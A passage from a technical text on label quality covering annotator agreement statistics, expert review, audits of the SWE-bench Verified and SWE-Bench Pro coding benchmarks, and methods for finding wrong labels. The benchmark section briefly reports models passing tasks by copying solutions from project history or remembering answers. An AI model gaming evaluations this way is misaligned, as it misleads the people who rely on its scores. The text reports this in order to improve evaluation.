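Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two agree. The chance agreement, $p_e$, is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance.

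It can compare two procedures as well as two people. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, studied retinal photographs from people with diabetes, which can damage the retina and cause blindness. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs separately, then discussed each one they had graded differently until they agreed. The table compares the majority vote before discussion with the final grade.

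| | Final grade: moderate or worse | Final grade: none or mild | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote: moderate or worse | 185 | 10 | 195 |
| Majority vote: none or mild | 25 | 1,593 | 1,618 |
| Total | 210 | 1,603 | 1,813 |

The two procedures agree on 1,778 photographs, so $p_o$ is 0.981. The share of photographs rated "moderate or worse" is 10.8% under the vote and 11.6% under the final grade. By chance, both would give that rating for $0.108 \times 0.116$, or 1.2%, of photographs, and neither would for $0.892 \times 0.884$, or 78.9%. Adding these makes $p_e$ about 0.80, so kappa is about 0.90.

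On a common scale, a kappa of 0.80 or more is "strong". Yet the vote missed 25 of the 210 photographs with moderate or worse disease, or 12%. The many healthy eyes largely determine kappa, so a team that cares about a rare class should also report how many cases of that class the annotators found.

One team in Freeman and colleagues' study caught a careless annotator by mixing cases with known answers into the normal work. The annotator's accuracy was not much below everyone else's, but they worked unusually fast and had found almost none of the diseased cases, apparently because they marked nearly everything as healthy.

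Kappa works for two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels and a varying number of annotators. None of them measures whether the labels are correct. If a guideline leads everyone to call melanomas under fingernails bruises, two annotators who follow it can reach a kappa of 1 while mislabeling every one of those melanomas.

Annotators can mostly agree and still miss many errors, as Cecil and Freedman (2026) show in *Beyond Majority Vote*. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers checked chatbot answers to medical questions, section by section. Pairs of annotators agreed in 85% of comparisons, but nearly always that there was no error. They agreed that there was an error in only 2%. Medical experts then judged 834 sections. In nearly all of these, the annotators had disagreed or an AI judge had raised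 an objection. A single annotator had found only 21% of the errors identified in the resulting labels.

The 21% probably overstates the annotators' carelessness. For example, they were told not to verify references, but the experts could count a false citation as an error. The team could have seen a sign of trouble in Krippendorff's alpha, which was only about 0.15 despite the 85% agreement. Alpha would not have revealed the problem in the fingernail case.

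### Majority vote or discussion

In the retina study, each specialist alone detected between 74% and 82% of the moderate or worse cases, and taking their majority vote raised this to 88%. The specialists found the remaining cases only when they looked at the photographs again together and discussed them.

Krause and colleagues also had three general ophthalmologists grade the photographs. A retina specialist then examined the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the specialists' final grade. Missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, caused 36% of these disagreements. Another 20% were disputes over whether a mark was disease or an artefact, such as dust on the lens. Graders can mistake the same speck of dust for disease in many photographs, so extra votes may not remove the error.

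The discussions also improved the rules. The specialists started with different ideas about where one grade ended and the next began, and many disputes disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions.

Better test labels can change a developer's decisions. When the researchers tested models for mild or worse disease against the majority vote, higher-resolution images improved the AUC by less than 1%. When they tested against the grades reached through discussion, higher resolution raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984. Higher resolution helps because a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less in a lower-resolution image. But the majority vote had missed so many microaneurysms that finding them barely improved a model's score. A team that relied on the vote might have kept the lower-resolution images.

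The researchers needed discussed grades for only 0.22% of their development images, which they used to choose the model's settings. The final model performed about as well as individual specialists. It is unclear how much of this performance came from the better labels, because the model also had more training data, sharper images and a newer design than its predecessor. The discussed grades also retain any mistake that all three specialists made at the start, because they did not discuss photographs on which they already agreed.

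Having experts discuss their disagreements sometimes makes little difference. *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* compared two ways to settle disagreements between pathologists who had marked dividing cells in tumour tissue: a consensus between the original pathologists and the vote of a third. The two totals differed by 30 cells, or 0.22%, and models trained on the two versions scored 0.790 and 0.791 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The versions could still label individual cells differently, but the scores don't justify paying for the more expensive method here.

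Voting can also do worse than another way of combining experts' labels. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023), 11 intensive-care consultants at one Glasgow hospital rated the same 60 cases on a five-point severity scale, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.38. The researchers trained one model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 models on 2,600 cases from another dataset, where the average kappa between two models was 0.26.

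The outcomes of those 2,600 cases were known, because each patient had either left intensive care alive or died within the next hour. The researchers could therefore look for a "super expert" whose ratings produced the best model everywhere, but they concluded that there may not be one. A majority vote of all 11 consultants consistently gave a worse model than the best available. A vote limited to consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well usually did better. This result is tentative because there were only 60 training cases, and ratings that follow a simple but wrong rule can also be easy to reproduce.

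A likely reason for the mixed results is that discussion works best when one expert can show the others something they overlooked, such as a microaneurysm. Two consultants who weigh the same blood pressure differently may have nothing new to show each other.

### Expert errors and legitimate disagreement

Expertise can cause labelling errors. One ophthalmologist told Freeman and colleagues that the best annotator on a glaucoma project was an optometrist, because glaucoma specialists tended to trust their instincts and ignore the guideline. Some doctors labelled only the most serious disease in an image, as they might in a clinic, and left milder ones unmarked. Doctors may also start to under-diagnose a disease that appears more often in the dataset than among their own patients. In response, the teams had doctors retake tests on the guideline until they scored 100%, and described the patients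 the images came from.

Other disagreements are not errors. The measurement framework of Chew and colleagues, which split labelling error into parts due to the item, the annotator and the occasion, has a second version for tasks where people can reasonably differ. It replaces the single true label $\mu_j$ with one for each annotator:

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is the lasting difference between annotator $i$'s reading of item $j$ and the shared reading. An annotator who finds a joke offensive today and again next month has a different standard, but one who changes their answer may just have been tired.

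To find out whether annotators disagree because some items confuse everyone or because they hold different standards, a team can have them judge one another's labels. In the dataset of 500 sentence pairs, four annotators had explained their labels in writing. Two months later, they judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing whose it was. If the items are confusing, most of the variation in these verdicts should come from the items, whereas different standards should make more of it come from the judges and from particular pairs of people who accept or reject each other's reasoning.

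The estimated variance was 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for the person who wrote the label. Chew and colleagues take this as evidence of individual truths. A mixture seems a fairer reading, since the items mattered almost as much as the judges. With only four judges, one or two strict ones could also produce much of the variance between judges.

The framework is most useful for choosing a remedy. The table lists some measures that Chew and colleagues recommend when a task has one right answer.

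| Source of error | Before labelling | After labelling |
|---|---|---|
| The item | Clarify the guideline and try out ambiguous items | Flag the item, or record how the votes split |
| The annotator | Select for expertise and practise on shared cases | Correct for each annotator's usual tendency |
| The occasion | Shorten sessions and vary the order of items | Remove rushed or inconsistent answers |

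If annotators reasonably differ, a team should keep their different labels instead of forcing a consensus. A model can then learn, for example, that 70% of annotators found a remark offensive, which a single label would not show.

Disagreement among experts doesn't always mean that a question is open. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met certain criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They disagreed on 28.0% of those where the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where medicine had no clear answer, they disagreed on only 13.4%, perhaps because doctors can agree that the evidence is uncertain.

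This suggests adding the missing facts to a case before asking more experts about it. The gain may be modest, because uncertainty from missing facts explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Replacing strict or lenient physicians would also help little, since differences between individuals accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Some of the remaining variation may come from physicians who would answer differently if they saw the same case again. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists saw the same breast biopsies twice and repeated a diagnosis of atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) only 53% of the time.

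### What one settled rule is worth

Fixing a faulty rule can correct more labels than checking labels one at a time, as an invented example shows. Suppose an expert can check one label a minute and 5% of the labels are wrong. In an hour, the expert checks 60 labels and corrects three. Suppose also that one unclear rule governs 2,000 labels, of which 30% are wrong. If the expert settles the rule in an hour, the team can correct 600 labels, but somebody still has to apply the new rule.

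| Use of the expert's time | Hours | Labels corrected | Corrections per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 60 single labels | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Settle the rule and let a script apply it | 1 | 600 | 600 |
| Settle the rule and reread all 2,000 labels | 34.3 | 600 | 17.5 |

A script is enough if the new rule only merges two classes, such as mopeds and motorcycles. If somebody has to look at every image again, the advantage shrinks from 200 times to about six. Let $N$ be the number of labels under the rule, $q$ the share of them that are wrong, $e$ the error rate among ordinary labels, $t$ the time to check one label and $T$ the time to settle the rule. With rereading, settling the rule corrects more labels per hour whenever

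$$N > \frac{eT}{t\,(q-e)}$$

In the example, this is true for any rule that governs more than 12 labels, or more than 240 if the dispute takes 20 hours of expert time. As $N$ grows, the advantage approaches $q/e$, which is six here, so there is no advantage if the labels under the rule are no worse than the rest.

The advantage also disappears if the team has to search the whole dataset to find the affected labels, or if the experts legitimately disagree in a way that no rule can settle. A wrong decision can introduce many errors at once. If the experts choose the interpretation that produced the 600 errors and apply it everywhere, they will make the 1,400 correct labels wrong.

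The retina study had a rule like this. Fatty deposits near the centre of the retina can be a sign of swelling that needs treatment. Some specialists counted deposits within two disc diameters of the centre (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye), but the protocol's limit was one. Once the specialists noticed the difference, they reassessed only the photographs that might show the condition. Krause and colleagues left the original grades for this condition out of their later analysis. The grades on the images used to choose the model's settings still followed the two-diameter rule, so the developers were working with two definitions of the same condition.

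Counting corrections probably understates the value of fixing a labeling rule, because errors that recur on one kind of example do more harm than scattered ones. Checking individual labels is still necessary because that is often how a team discovers that a rule needs fixing.

### Two coding benchmarks

Software engineering provided an unusually public test of expert review, because later audits checked the reviewers' work. SWE-bench consists of programming tasks that, like those in SWE-Gym, give the model an issue to read and use hidden tests to grade its fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 of these tasks. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully.

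Three developers separately rated each task from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe) on whether the issue gave enough information and whether the tests would reject valid fixes. OpenAI discarded a task if any of them gave it a 2 or 3 or reported another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI selected 500 of the rest for a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new benchmark, compared with 16% on the original. Part of the rise came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

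Removing a task when any one developer objects is stricter than requiring a majority. If each developer had a 60% chance of noticing a fault, independently of the others, at least one of three would notice it 94% of the time, but a majority would notice it only 65% of the time. However, one mistaken objection is enough to remove a good task. The chances also aren't independent, because a fault that is hard for one developer to see is hard for the others too.

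Many faults got through the original review. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks from the benchmark. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The audit found material faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). All three original developers had rated each of these 82 tasks as sound or as having only minor problems.

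In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the issue didn't mention. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, came from a code change that fixed three problems. The issue describes only one of them but the tests check all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed.

The 59.4% applies only to these 138 tasks, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. As in SWE-Gym, such a selection probably contains an unusually large share of faulty tests. The fault rate for all 500 tasks would be 16.4% if the other 362 were all sound, and about 24% if a tenth of them were faulty.

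o3's success on the other tasks doesn't show that those tasks are sound. A model may solve a flawed task because the tests accept wrong fixes or because it remembers the answer from training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that were almost impossible to solve from the issue alone. In one case, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the issue didn't mention, along with the software version that had introduced it.

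OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* by Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describes all of the benchmark's tasks as "human-verified". According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, people built the software environments, expanded the issues and checked whether the tests were relevant and gave stable results.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after auditing the 731 public tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the code, ran tests and studied failed attempts before a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task.

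| | AI agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share with overly weak tests as the main fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |

Both reviews covered the same 286 tasks, so they must agree on at least 163 broken ones ($200 + 249 - 286$) and could agree on all 200. The true number is probably near the top of this range, because the engineers' most common verdict was never "not broken" for a flagged task. The 74% overlap that OpenAI reports refers to the types of fault the reviewers assigned, not the number of tasks.

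Some of the faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space while the hidden test requires two. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall, although neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

Faulty tasks can raise a model's score as well as lower it, because some of them can still be passed. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and no model could score above 70% if 30% of the tasks rejected every answer. Weak tests accept incomplete fixes, and The Decoder reports that some models had copied the solution from the project's history.

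Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. The trail would contain the results of audits, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. This would have helped readers of both benchmarks, since they can't learn from a label like "verified" what the reviewers checked or how much they missed.

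### How far AI can replace expert reviewers

The SWE-Bench Pro audit suggests that AI agents can find most of the broken tasks that engineers find, at least when a researcher makes the final decision. The engineers judged more tasks broken and more often saw several faults in one task. It is unclear whether they were more accurate, because OpenAI reports no third review of the tasks on which the two methods differed. The engineers also saw the AI's analysis after forming their first opinion, so their final verdicts were not fully independent of it.

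In the study of chatbot answers, an AI judge, GPT-5, caught 71% of the errors when medical experts had the final word and 80% when professional fact-checkers did, compared with about 20% for a single human annotator. In both cases, 90% of the sections it flagged contained an error. These figures are somewhat biased towards the judge, because its objections helped to decide which sections the adjudicators saw. Scores were lower in new runs that played no part in the selection, but the judge still found far more errors than an annotator.

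Medical experts also found an error in 173 of the 834 adjudicated sections that the judge had passed. The experts were fallible too. When two of them judged the same section, they disagreed 19% of the time, and two fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time. The adjudicators could read comments from the annotators and the judge, so some may have accepted a persuasive but wrong comment.

A useful AI reviewer can look useless when it is scored against poor human labels. When Cecil and Freedman scored the AI judge only against sections on which all the original annotators had agreed, 2% of its objections appeared to be right. Most of the objections counted as false alarms pointed to real errors that every annotator had missed. A team that tests an AI reviewer should therefore have experts examine a sample of its objections before rejecting the reviewer.

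A model can also match the experts' level of agreement and still share their blind spots. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, which was between 55% and 75% of the time. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports that strong models came close to the agreement of individual physicians but showed bias in their ratings and rarely abstained. If a model answers when a physician would have abstained, the team doesn't learn that the case needs another opinion.

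For now, the best use of AI reviewers is to propose suspect labels for experts to decide on. Experts should also check some labels that nobody has flagged. Cecil and Freedman, for example, included 35 sections that the annotators and the judge had passed. They expected an error in each because they had designed the prompt to produce one. Experts will still miss some problems, such as a trait that one model passes to another through correct data.

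## Using a model to rank suspect labels

An expert who checks one label a minute would need about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, to check 400,000 labels. Most teams can have an expert check only a small part of a dataset that size, so they use a model to decide which labels the expert should read first. The model learns from the whole dataset, and a program then looks for examples whose labels don't fit what the model has learned. If one photograph of a cat is labeled "dog" and thousands of others are labeled correctly, the program will probably flag the mislabeled one.

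### Confident learning

The best-known method of this kind is confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019), which works with any classifier that gives a probability for each class.

The team first needs out-of-sample predictions, which come from a model that has not trained on the example it is predicting, because a network that has memorised a wrong label will repeat it. Teams usually split the data into, say, four parts, train a model on three and predict the fourth, and repeat this until every example has a prediction.

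The second step sets a threshold for each class, because models tend to be more confident about some classes than others. The threshold for class $j$ is the average probability that the model gives to $j$ among the $n_j$ examples with that label:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x\ \text{labelled}\ j} \hat p(j \mid x)$$

An example's likely label is the class whose probability reaches that class's threshold. If several classes reach their thresholds, the method uses the most probable one, and if none does, it leaves the example out of its count. Here are six invented photographs of moles.

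| Photograph | Given label | Probability of "cancer" | Probability of "harmless" | Likely label | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancer | 0.70 | 0.30 | Cancer | +0.40 |
| 2 | Cancer | 0.45 | 0.55 | Cancer | -0.10 |
| 3 | Cancer | 0.05 | 0.95 | Harmless | -0.90 |
| 4 | Harmless | 0.05 | 0.95 | Harmless | +0.90 |
| 5 | Harmless | 0.10 | 0.90 | Harmless | +0.80 |
| 6 | Harmless | 0.45 | 0.55 | Cancer | +0.10 |

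The threshold for "cancer" is the average of 0.70, 0.45 and 0.05, which is 0.40. For "harmless" it is the average of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55, which is 0.80. Photographs 2 and 6 both have a probability of 0.45 for "cancer", which is above the threshold, and 0.55 for "harmless", which is below it. The likely label for both is therefore "cancer", so photograph 6, which is labelled "harmless", is suspect and photograph 2 is not. A simpler rule that flags every label other than the one with the highest predicted probability would flag photograph 2 instead.

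The third step counts given labels against likely ones.

| | Likely cancer | Likely harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Given label: cancer | 2 | 1 |
| Given label: harmless | 1 | 2 |

The two photographs off the diagonal have suspect labels, so the method estimates that a third of the labels are wrong. On a real dataset, it also rescales each row to account for the examples it left out.

The last step ranks the suspects by margin, lowest first. The margin is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class. Photograph 3 comes first and photograph 6 second. A common variant uses the table only to estimate the number of errors, then flags that many examples with the lowest margins. It would flag photographs 3 and 2, so whether a borderline case is flagged depends on the version a team uses.

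The table is useful even before anyone reads the list of suspect labels, because a large number in one cell often points to a fault in the set of classes, which a team can resolve with one decision. On ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the label "projectile", a broader class that includes missiles, and they found two separate classes for the same swimsuit, the maillot.

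Northcutt and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds every error exactly, even if the predicted probabilities are somewhat off. One condition is that errors depend only on the true class, not on what the example looks like. The melanomas under fingernails that annotators labelled harmless break this condition.

### The 2021 audit of ten test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) describe the first large use of confident learning, an audit of ten popular test sets. They showed each flagged example to five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, except in the two largest datasets, Amazon Reviews and QuickDraw, where workers checked a random sample of the flags. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

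| Dataset | Content | Flagged labels checked | Confirmed wrong | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 2,360 | 458 | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 2,235 | 585 | 26% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
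| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 73% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 88% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 90% |

On average, the workers confirmed errors in 51% of the flagged labels, and at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong. At the time, many researchers treated these labels as correct.

The confirmed errors are a minimum, because nobody had checked the unflagged examples. Northcutt and colleagues therefore had experts review 1,934 ImageNet pictures, about half of them flagged. The experts spent 67 seconds on each picture, compared with five seconds for the online workers, and found errors in 41.4% of the flagged pictures and 16.0% of the unflagged ones.

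Flagged pictures were thus 2.6 times as likely to have a label error, but only 11% of pictures were flagged. Across all 50,000 pictures, these rates give roughly 2,250 errors among flagged pictures and 7,100 among the rest, so the list contained only about a quarter of the errors. The true error rate was close to 20%, not the 6% implied by the flags. More than half of the errors without a flag were pictures that fitted two classes, where the given label was incomplete rather than false. The list contained a larger share of the clear mistakes, about 40% of the pictures for which the experts preferred the model's suggested label to the given one.

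### Watching the model learn

Networks usually fit common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a wrongly labelled example tends to have a high loss for much of the training run, even if its loss ends near zero. Suppose a team records the loss of two examples at four points in training. The correctly labelled example has losses of 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and the wrongly labelled one has losses of 2.5, 3.0, 2.0 and 0.1. Their final losses are the same, but their average losses are about 0.7 and 1.9.

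Area under the margin, which Pleiss and colleagues proposed in 2020, is the model's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other class, averaged over training. If a cat is mislabelled "dog", the model will favour "cat" while it is still learning from thousands of correctly labelled cats, so the average for that example will be low. Methods like this need records of each example from the whole training run, so a team that receives only a finished model can't use them.

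A related method checks labels in videos that the model has not trained on. In *Loss Knows Best*, Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 50 videos of gallbladder operations, with each frame labeled as one of seven phases of surgery. They saved the model after each of 200 passes through the data, then ran all 200 versions on other videos and averaged each frame's loss across them.

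The researchers had inserted errors into these other videos, giving some stretches the wrong phase label in ten of them and swapping the labels of two neighbouring phases in ten more. The average loss separated mislabelled frames from correctly labelled ones with an AUC of 0.92 for wrong phases and 0.79 for swapped ones. The loss from the final version of the model alone reached 0.82 and 0.45, the second slightly worse than guessing.

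A model can flag a wrong label only if its input includes the information that makes the label implausible. A network that looked at one frame at a time was even better at finding wrong phases, with an AUC of 0.98, but it scored 0.48 on swapped phases because each frame looked plausible on its own.

These errors were artificial, and mistakes by real annotators may be subtler, such as marking the start of a phase a few seconds late. A high loss can also come from a rare event or an unclear picture. This is a particular worry in surgery, where a team that deleted flagged frames without review might remove an unusual complication that was labelled correctly.

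### The label-swap audit

Sometimes a team has only the finished model and its training data, for instance after buying both from another company. If the model has memorised the wrong labels in that data, its loss on them is low and its predictions match them. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a method for this case.

Their method uses gradients. An example's gradient is the list of changes to the model's adjustable numbers that would reduce the loss on that example. Once the model has fitted a label, the gradient is tiny, but its pattern still carries information. The label-swap audit therefore removes the size and keeps the pattern:

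$$q_i(y) = \frac{|g_i(y)|}{\lVert g_i(y)\rVert_1}$$

Here $g_i(y)$ is the gradient of example $i$ with label $y$, limited to certain layers of the network. This gradient depends on both the picture and the label. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" activates the parts of the network that respond to cats, but the correction that flows back through the network is the one for dogs, so the resulting gradient is typical of neither class.

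The audit computes the average pattern of each class. Let $s_i(y, k)$ be the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns, between the pattern of example $i$ with label $y$ and the average pattern of class $k$. The audit scores how well the label fits by comparing its own class with the closest rival:

$$m_i(y) = s_i(y, y) - \max_{k \neq y} s_i(y, k)$$

The audit then relabels the example as the other class it most resembles and computes $m_i$ again. If the new label fits better than the old one, the audit flags the example and proposes the new label as a correction. Nobody has to choose a threshold or supply clean labels.

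Li and colleagues tested this on a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had given 40% of the pictures a wrong label. They trained an image model until it reproduced 99% of those wrong labels, so checking where its predictions disagreed with the labels found only 1% of the errors. The label-swap audit found 72% of the errors, and 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong. It took 14 seconds to check 5,000 pictures.

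Across 11 noisy versions of image datasets, 94% of the labels the audit flagged were wrong, compared with 85% of those flagged by confident learning. The two methods were about equally good at ranking wrong labels above right ones, but confident learning needed four extra training runs. When the researchers removed the flagged images and trained again, accuracy on clean test images rose in all 22 combinations of dataset and model, by an average of 11.6 points. Removing the same number of random images changed accuracy by less than two points.

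| Method | What it needs besides the examples and labels | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | Several extra training runs | 51% of flags right on ten test sets, 85% on 11 noisy image datasets |
| Average loss or margin over training | Records or saved versions from the whole training run | AUC of 0.92 and 0.79 for average loss on inserted errors in surgical videos |
| Label-swap audit | The finished model, with access to its gradients | 94% of flags right on the same 11 image datasets |

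The precision figures in the table are not directly comparable because the datasets had different error rates. In most of the 11 image datasets, between 16% and 60% of labels were wrong, so even a mediocre list would contain many errors. In the ten test sets, a few per cent of labels were wrong. One of the 11 datasets was closer to this, with 5% wrong labels. Of the labels the audit flagged there, 89% were wrong, but it found only 24% of the errors. Most of the errors in that dataset were on pictures that people also found hard, and the audit found only 11% to 18% of those.

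The audit was also much weaker on text, with an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.95 for pictures. In most tests with artificial errors, where about 40% of the labels were wrong, it flagged 12% or less. Once a model has memorised the label errors, the share of labels flagged is best read as a minimum for the share that are wrong.

### Labels that are missing

In object detection, an annotator can overlook an object, which leaves no label to rank. The usual remedy is to run a detector on the images and list the predicted boxes that no annotator drew. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) tested several versions of this method on the pedestrians in KITTI, a public dataset of street scenes.

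A very careful relabelling of 1,497 pictures showed that at least 18% of the pedestrians had no label or a badly placed box. There were 330 such errors under the main settings. One detector proposed boxes for 186 of them and another for 260, so they missed 44% and 21%. When very small figures were also counted, up to 66% of the errors went unnoticed. A detector can't flag a label error if it misses the pedestrian, and small or half-hidden pedestrians are hard for both annotators and detectors to spot.

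Careless review of such a list can make the dataset worse. The quickest procedure asked 11 people whether each box showed a pedestrian, and it introduced more errors than it removed. Results improved when reviewers answered two simpler questions (whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing) and when more people looked at disputed boxes, but this took about twice as long per box.

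### When the model has learned the error

All of these methods judge a label using a model trained on other labels. If the same mistake is common among those labels, the model will treat it as normal. The clearest evidence comes from RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. It is the standard test for programs that sort documents into types, and its 16 categories include letter, memo, invoice and budget. Its creators never published definitions of them.

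Larson and Leach report a full audit in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (October 2026). They first read 1,000 pages from each category and wrote the missing definitions. Where two categories overlapped, they followed the more common labeling. For example, scanned cheques made up 8.8% of the budget pages but only 3.8% of the invoices, so the authors classed cheques as budgets.

Seven student volunteers then spent about two years comparing all 400,000 pages with the definitions. They worked in batches of 1,000 pages from one category and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each page. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers, and revised the definitions when a new kind of borderline case appeared. The reviewers' Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 on a sample of 1,500 pages.

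The audit found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong. About half of the mislabeled pages fitted none of the 16 categories, while 3.8% of all pages belonged in a different category and 1.5% fitted more than one. The error rate was 1.5% for résumés and 31% for letters. Of the relabeled letters, 84% became memos.

These rates depend partly on definitions that Larson and Leach wrote long after the labels were assigned, and they admit that the line between letters and memos is often unclear. Another team might draw that line elsewhere and count fewer errors. But the best published model matches 98.8% of the test labels. If about 10% of those labels are wrong, the model must reproduce nearly 90% of the errors. Near-copies probably helped it do so, since 35% of the test pages have one in the training data.

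Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, using predictions from 11 models trained on the training pages. For this comparison, they also counted "unsure" labels as wrong, which gave a label error rate of 11.8%.

| | Confident learning, range over 11 models |
|---|---|
| Estimated share of wrong labels | 2.0% to 6.0% |
| Pages flagged | 2.2% to 6.6% |
| Flags that were right | 39.7% to 57.1% |
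| Wrong labels found | 10.5% to 22.8% |

The precision is similar to that of the 2021 audit, so a team that checked only the flagged pages would have thought the method was working well while missing at least three quarters of the errors. Among letters, the category with the most errors, confident learning found 12% of the errors. Simply flagging every page where the model's prediction differed from the label found more, between 23.5% and 38.4%, at similar precision.

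Some pages in the archive show how this happens. They contain only a notice that the image is not available online. They belong to none of the categories, but most have the label "advertisement". The test set has 54 of these pages, and all 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every one as an advertisement. A ranked list could therefore expose only the 11 of these 54 wrong labels that were not "advertisement", and the suggested correction for those would be "advertisement", which is also wrong.

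A more accurate model doesn't necessarily find more wrong labels. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the 11, found the fewest. The 2021 audit had a similar result on the ImageNet pictures whose labels it had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first of 34 models when scored against the original wrong labels but 29th against the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. This comparison may overstate ResNet-18's performance, because a closely related network had selected the suspect pictures. Even so, both results suggest that a stronger model can also be better at learning the annotators' mistakes.

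Larson and Leach argue that area under the margin and ranking by loss must have the same weakness, though they measured it only for confident learning. Nobody has yet tried the label-swap audit on this kind of error. In its tests with artificial errors, the pictures given wrong labels were chosen at random within each class, so those results don't show whether it would find the melanomas under fingernails.

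### Reading a random sample as well

Ranking was still useful on RVL-CDIP. Among the 4,719 test pages with the lowest scores, between 34.5% and 40.0% had a wrong label, about three times the share among all pages. An expert who wants to correct as many individual labels as possible in limited time should start with the lowest-scoring pages. But the number of flagged labels is a poor estimate of the number of errors, so a short list is no evidence that a dataset is clean.

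A random sample gives a much better estimate of the error rate. In an earlier study, Larson and his colleagues read 1,000 training pages from each category and estimated an error rate of 8.1%, not counting pages that fitted more than one category. The full review later found 9.0% on the same basis. They suspect the sample estimate was slightly too low because some patterns are visible only to someone who reads a whole category.

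The sample should include examples on which the model and the label agree, since any error they share will be among those. Suppose that a model agrees with 9,500 of 10,000 labels. Of the 500 labels it disagrees with, 250 are unrelated slips, which an expert corrects by reading all 500. Among the 9,500 agreements, 285 labels are wrong because of one unclear rule. An expert who reads 500 random agreements finds only about 15 errors, but if all 15 are of the same kind, they reveal the rule, and the team can then search for the other 270.

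Sampling each class separately also makes sense, because error rates in RVL-CDIP differed by a factor of 20 between categories. The number of examples to read depends mostly on how rare an error the team wants to catch.

At least part of the sample should go to someone who can judge whether a label is true, not only whether it follows the guideline.

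## How many training examples to inspect

A random sample of 100 examples will almost certainly include a fault that affects 8% of a dataset and miss one that affects 0.01%. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had training errors at both rates. A short calculation gives the sample size needed to catch each one.

### The chance of finding a fault

Suppose that a share $p$ of the examples has a certain fault. A randomly drawn example is free of it with probability $1-p$, and all of $n$ examples are free of it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The sample therefore contains at least one faulty example with probability

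$$1-(1-p)^n$$

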